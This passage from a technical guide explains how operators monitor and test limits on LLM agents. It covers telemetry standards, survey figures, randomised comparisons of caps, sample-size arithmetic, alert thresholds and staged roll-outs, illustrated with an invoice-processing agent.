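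OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring software, is working on one for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's version, the model, the maximum length of a response, the tokens used, the reason the model stopped and the type of any error. A separate field holds the number of tokens read from the cache, which should fall sharply when software keeps altering an agent's history, as it did in Claude Code. None of the required or recommended fields for an agent's run covers compactions or waiting for approval, so operators have to add their own.

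The format may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released it by 21 August. The format includes a standard way to attach the result of a quality check to a run, but another program or a person has to do the checking. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey published in November, found that other attempts to structure agent logs had not converged on a common format.

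Several coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Copilot in VS Code, can export records through OpenTelemetry. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the records leave out prompts and the arguments of tool calls by default, because they may contain sensitive data. Without the arguments, an operator can't tell six retries of one query from six different queries. A harness can solve this by storing a short code calculated from the arguments, which is the same for identical calls but doesn't reveal their content.

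Survey estimates of how many companies keep such records vary. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 89 per cent of organisations had some monitoring for their agents and that 62 per cent could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among those with agents in production, the figures were 94 and 71.5 per cent. Only 52.4 per cent tested their agents on fixed sets of tasks. The survey covered more than 1,300 practitioners in November and December 2025, according to NoCode.tech's *The LangChain Report Proves Quality, Not Cost, Is Killing AI Agents*.

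Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report* surveyed more than 500 people who make IT decisions for their companies. It found that 85 per cent planned to monitor their language-model applications, but only 8 per cent had finished setting this up and 41 per cent had not started. Much of the gap between Elastic's and LangChain's figures comes from the wording of the questions, since "some monitoring" is a far lower standard than a finished system. LangChain's respondents are also more likely to be building agents themselves. Both companies sell monitoring tools, and neither set of figures shows how many operators record why a run stopped or whether anyone checked the result.

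### Lifting a limit for a random share of runs

Suppose the invoice agent's success rate falls in the month after its operator lowers a cap. The lower cap may have caused the drop, but the provider may also have updated the model, or that month's invoices may have been harder. Comparing the two months can't separate these causes.

The operator can separate them by lifting the limit for a random share of runs. Software chooses which runs before they start, and both groups use the same model and harness during the same period. The two groups' tasks are then equally hard on average, and any update to the model affects both groups. The table gives illustrative success rates, ignoring random variation.

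| | With the limit | Without the limit | Likely cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 70% | 70% | – |
| After it, case A | 64% | 70% | The limit |
| After it, case B | 64% | 64% | The model, the harness or the tasks |
| After it, case C | 60% | 64% | The limit and something else |

In case B, the operator can rerun a fixed set of old batches. If the agent now does worse on those too, the model or harness has probably changed. If it does as well as before, the new invoices are probably harder.

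The operator has to count every run in the group that the software assigned it to, including runs that staff stopped by hand. If staff tend to stop long runs and the operator leaves those out, the group without a limit will look better than it is. The emergency ceiling should stay in place for both groups. This method suits limits on compute and memory but not limits that prevent harm. For example, the operator shouldn't test a ban on emailing unregistered addresses by lifting it for a random tenth of runs.

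### How many runs the comparison needs

To compare two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the operator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, which means a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the limit has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 70 to 67 per cent,

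*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,750

The comparison therefore takes about 7,500 runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many. Lifting the limit for only a tenth of runs costs less per run but raises the total to about 20,400 runs, including 2,040 without a limit.

The operator also has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the limit has no effect but the operator checks the results ten times and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 19 per cent.

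At 100 batches a month, the invoice agent would need more than six years to complete 7,500 runs. Its operator can learn faster by counting correct invoices instead of successful batches, if software can check every invoice, for example against the amount the company finally paid. Suppose 97 per cent of invoices are correct without the limit, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 95 per cent. The formula gives about 1,500 invoices per group. But errors in the same batch tend to have a common cause, so 60 invoices from one batch provide less information than 60 from different batches. If the correlation between invoices in the same batch is 0.05, each group needs about four times as many invoices, or 99 batches of 60. The agent would complete both groups in two months.

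If the agent isn't told about a cap, the operator needs even fewer runs to test it, because the cap has no effect until a run reaches it. The operator can wait until then to choose at random whether the run stops or continues. In the illustrative log of 1,000 invoice runs, 50 passed 20 million tokens, and half of those eventually succeeded. A cap at 20 million would lower the overall success rate from 90 to 87.5 per cent, and detecting that fall by comparing all runs would take about 5,000 of them. Among runs that reach the cap, the success rate is 50 per cent if they continue and zero if they stop. Detecting that difference takes 12 runs in each group, and the agent would produce those 24 in about 480 runs.

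This shortcut doesn't work for reasoning effort, a visible countdown or a limit on message length, because these affect the agent from its first step.

### Running the same tasks under both settings

The operator can also run each task under both settings. Tasks that succeed both times or fail both times then reveal nothing about the difference. Only tasks with different outcomes matter, and the number of tasks needed is about 7.84 × *d* ÷ *δ*², where *d* is the share of tasks with different outcomes and *δ* is the fall in the success rate. For a fall of 3 percentage points:

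| Share of tasks with different outcomes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 43% (the two outcomes on a task are unrelated) | about 3,750 |
| 17% | about 1,450 |
| 3% (the limit only turns successes into failures) | about 260 |

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) analyses the most favourable case, in which all differences in task outcomes are in the same direction. Even then, at least six tasks must have different outcomes for the result to be statistically significant. If a change truly improves 5 per cent of tasks, a test on 60 tasks detects the improvement only 7.9 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time requires 157 tasks.

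Real agents rarely come close to this case, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In the AppWorld tests by Min and colleagues, 16.6 per cent of tasks had different outcomes in two runs with the same setup and the full history. The middle row of the table, with 2,900 runs instead of 7,500, is therefore more realistic.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own design. The planned experiment compares 288 pairs of starting points, with three repetitions under each condition, and can reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points or more. An earlier version claimed a minimum of 4 to 5 points.

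To use paired tests, the operator of the invoice agent would replay old batches against a copy of the database and send emails to a test mailbox. These tests cover only part of the job because they can't reproduce suppliers' replies to new questions. They can rule out a large decline before release, and the operator can then use randomised live runs to check for a smaller one.

### Setting alerts

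Some events, such as an email to a disputed supplier or a run that starts without a spending cap, should trigger an alert to a person the first time they happen. Others are normal in small numbers and should trigger an alert only when their count passes a threshold.

The operator can calculate this threshold from the expected rate. If the cap is at the 99th percentile, about one of the invoice agent's 100 monthly runs should reach it. Four or more would reach it by chance in 1.8 per cent of months, so an alert set at four would give a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the true rate rises to 5 per cent, the alert has a 74 per cent chance of going off within a month. An operator with 20 independent alerts like this would get at least one false alarm in about 31 per cent of months, so it is better to have a few alerts that people investigate.

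Unusually low numbers can also signal trouble. If refusals suddenly stop, the agent may have improved, but the gateway may also have stopped checking its calls. A fall in lookups per invoice or in the share of tokens read from the cache deserves attention too. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Operators can distinguish the two with a daily test run that deliberately triggers one refusal and one compaction. If neither appears in the records, the monitoring has failed.

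### Testing the limits before release

Before releasing a change, the operator should trigger every limit on purpose and confirm that the harness responds correctly, writes the right record and sends the alert. These tests should use the exact version the operator will release, because a fault in it may not appear in another version.

Tests must also cover conditions that never arise in short trials, such as a nearly full context window, an expired credential or a long pause. The memory fault in Claude Code appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A test could shorten that hour to a few seconds, then send several messages and compare the text that reached the model each time. The software was supposed to remove old reasoning only once, so any further removal would reveal the fault.

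Jarmak recommends testing recovery by stopping the software at five points between starting a task and permanently saving its result. The tester should write down the expected result before each test, so that a partial recovery isn't mistaken for a success.

The people or programs that check the agent's work also need testing. Jarmak describes 1,000 results, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would include about two defective results, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The operator of the invoice agent can instead plant 40 known errors among correct results and count how many the checker finds. This measures how well the checker works, but not how often the agent makes mistakes.

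### Gradual roll-out and return to the old setting

After its investigation, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also promised to gradually roll out any change that might lower the quality of the work, with a soak period in which the change stays in limited use long enough for slow faults to appear. The invoice agent's soak period should include the end of a month if that is when the largest batches arrive.

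A gradual roll-out can also serve as a randomised comparison if software chooses at random which runs get the new setting. If an agent succeeds in, say, 70 per cent of runs under the old setting, the operator can compare that with its success rate under the new one.

| Stage | Runs with the new setting | Runs with the old setting | Fall it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of runs | 100 | 1,900 | 14 points |
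| Half of runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 points |
| Half of runs, for longer | 3,750 | 3,750 | 3 points |

The small stage protects against severe failures, and the larger ones detect moderate declines. An operator with too few runs for the last stage may miss a 3-point fall, and should consider whether the saving is worth that risk. Operators should also introduce one change at a time so they know which one to undo.

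Operators can return to the old setting more easily if they have decided beforehand what will trigger the return. For the invoice agent, the trigger might be one email to a disputed supplier or a 10-point fall in the success rate after 200 runs. Restoring an old setting usually takes minutes and doesn't require knowing the cause of the problem, which can take weeks to investigate, as it did at Anthropic.

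Runs in progress can normally finish under the setting they started with, because changing it partway through would make them useless for comparison. If the new setting is causing harm, the harness should save and stop the runs that use it, then resume them under the old setting.

The operator then has to confirm that the old setting is back. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the length limits were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. An operator can check for the same problem by reading the settings in the records of new runs.

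Restoring the setting doesn't correct work that the agent has already done. If the invoice agent processed 50 batches under a faulty setting, the operator can find all 3,000 invoices in its records. A clerk can start with the ones where the agent didn't look up a purchase order, then check a random sample of the rest to decide whether the whole set needs another review.
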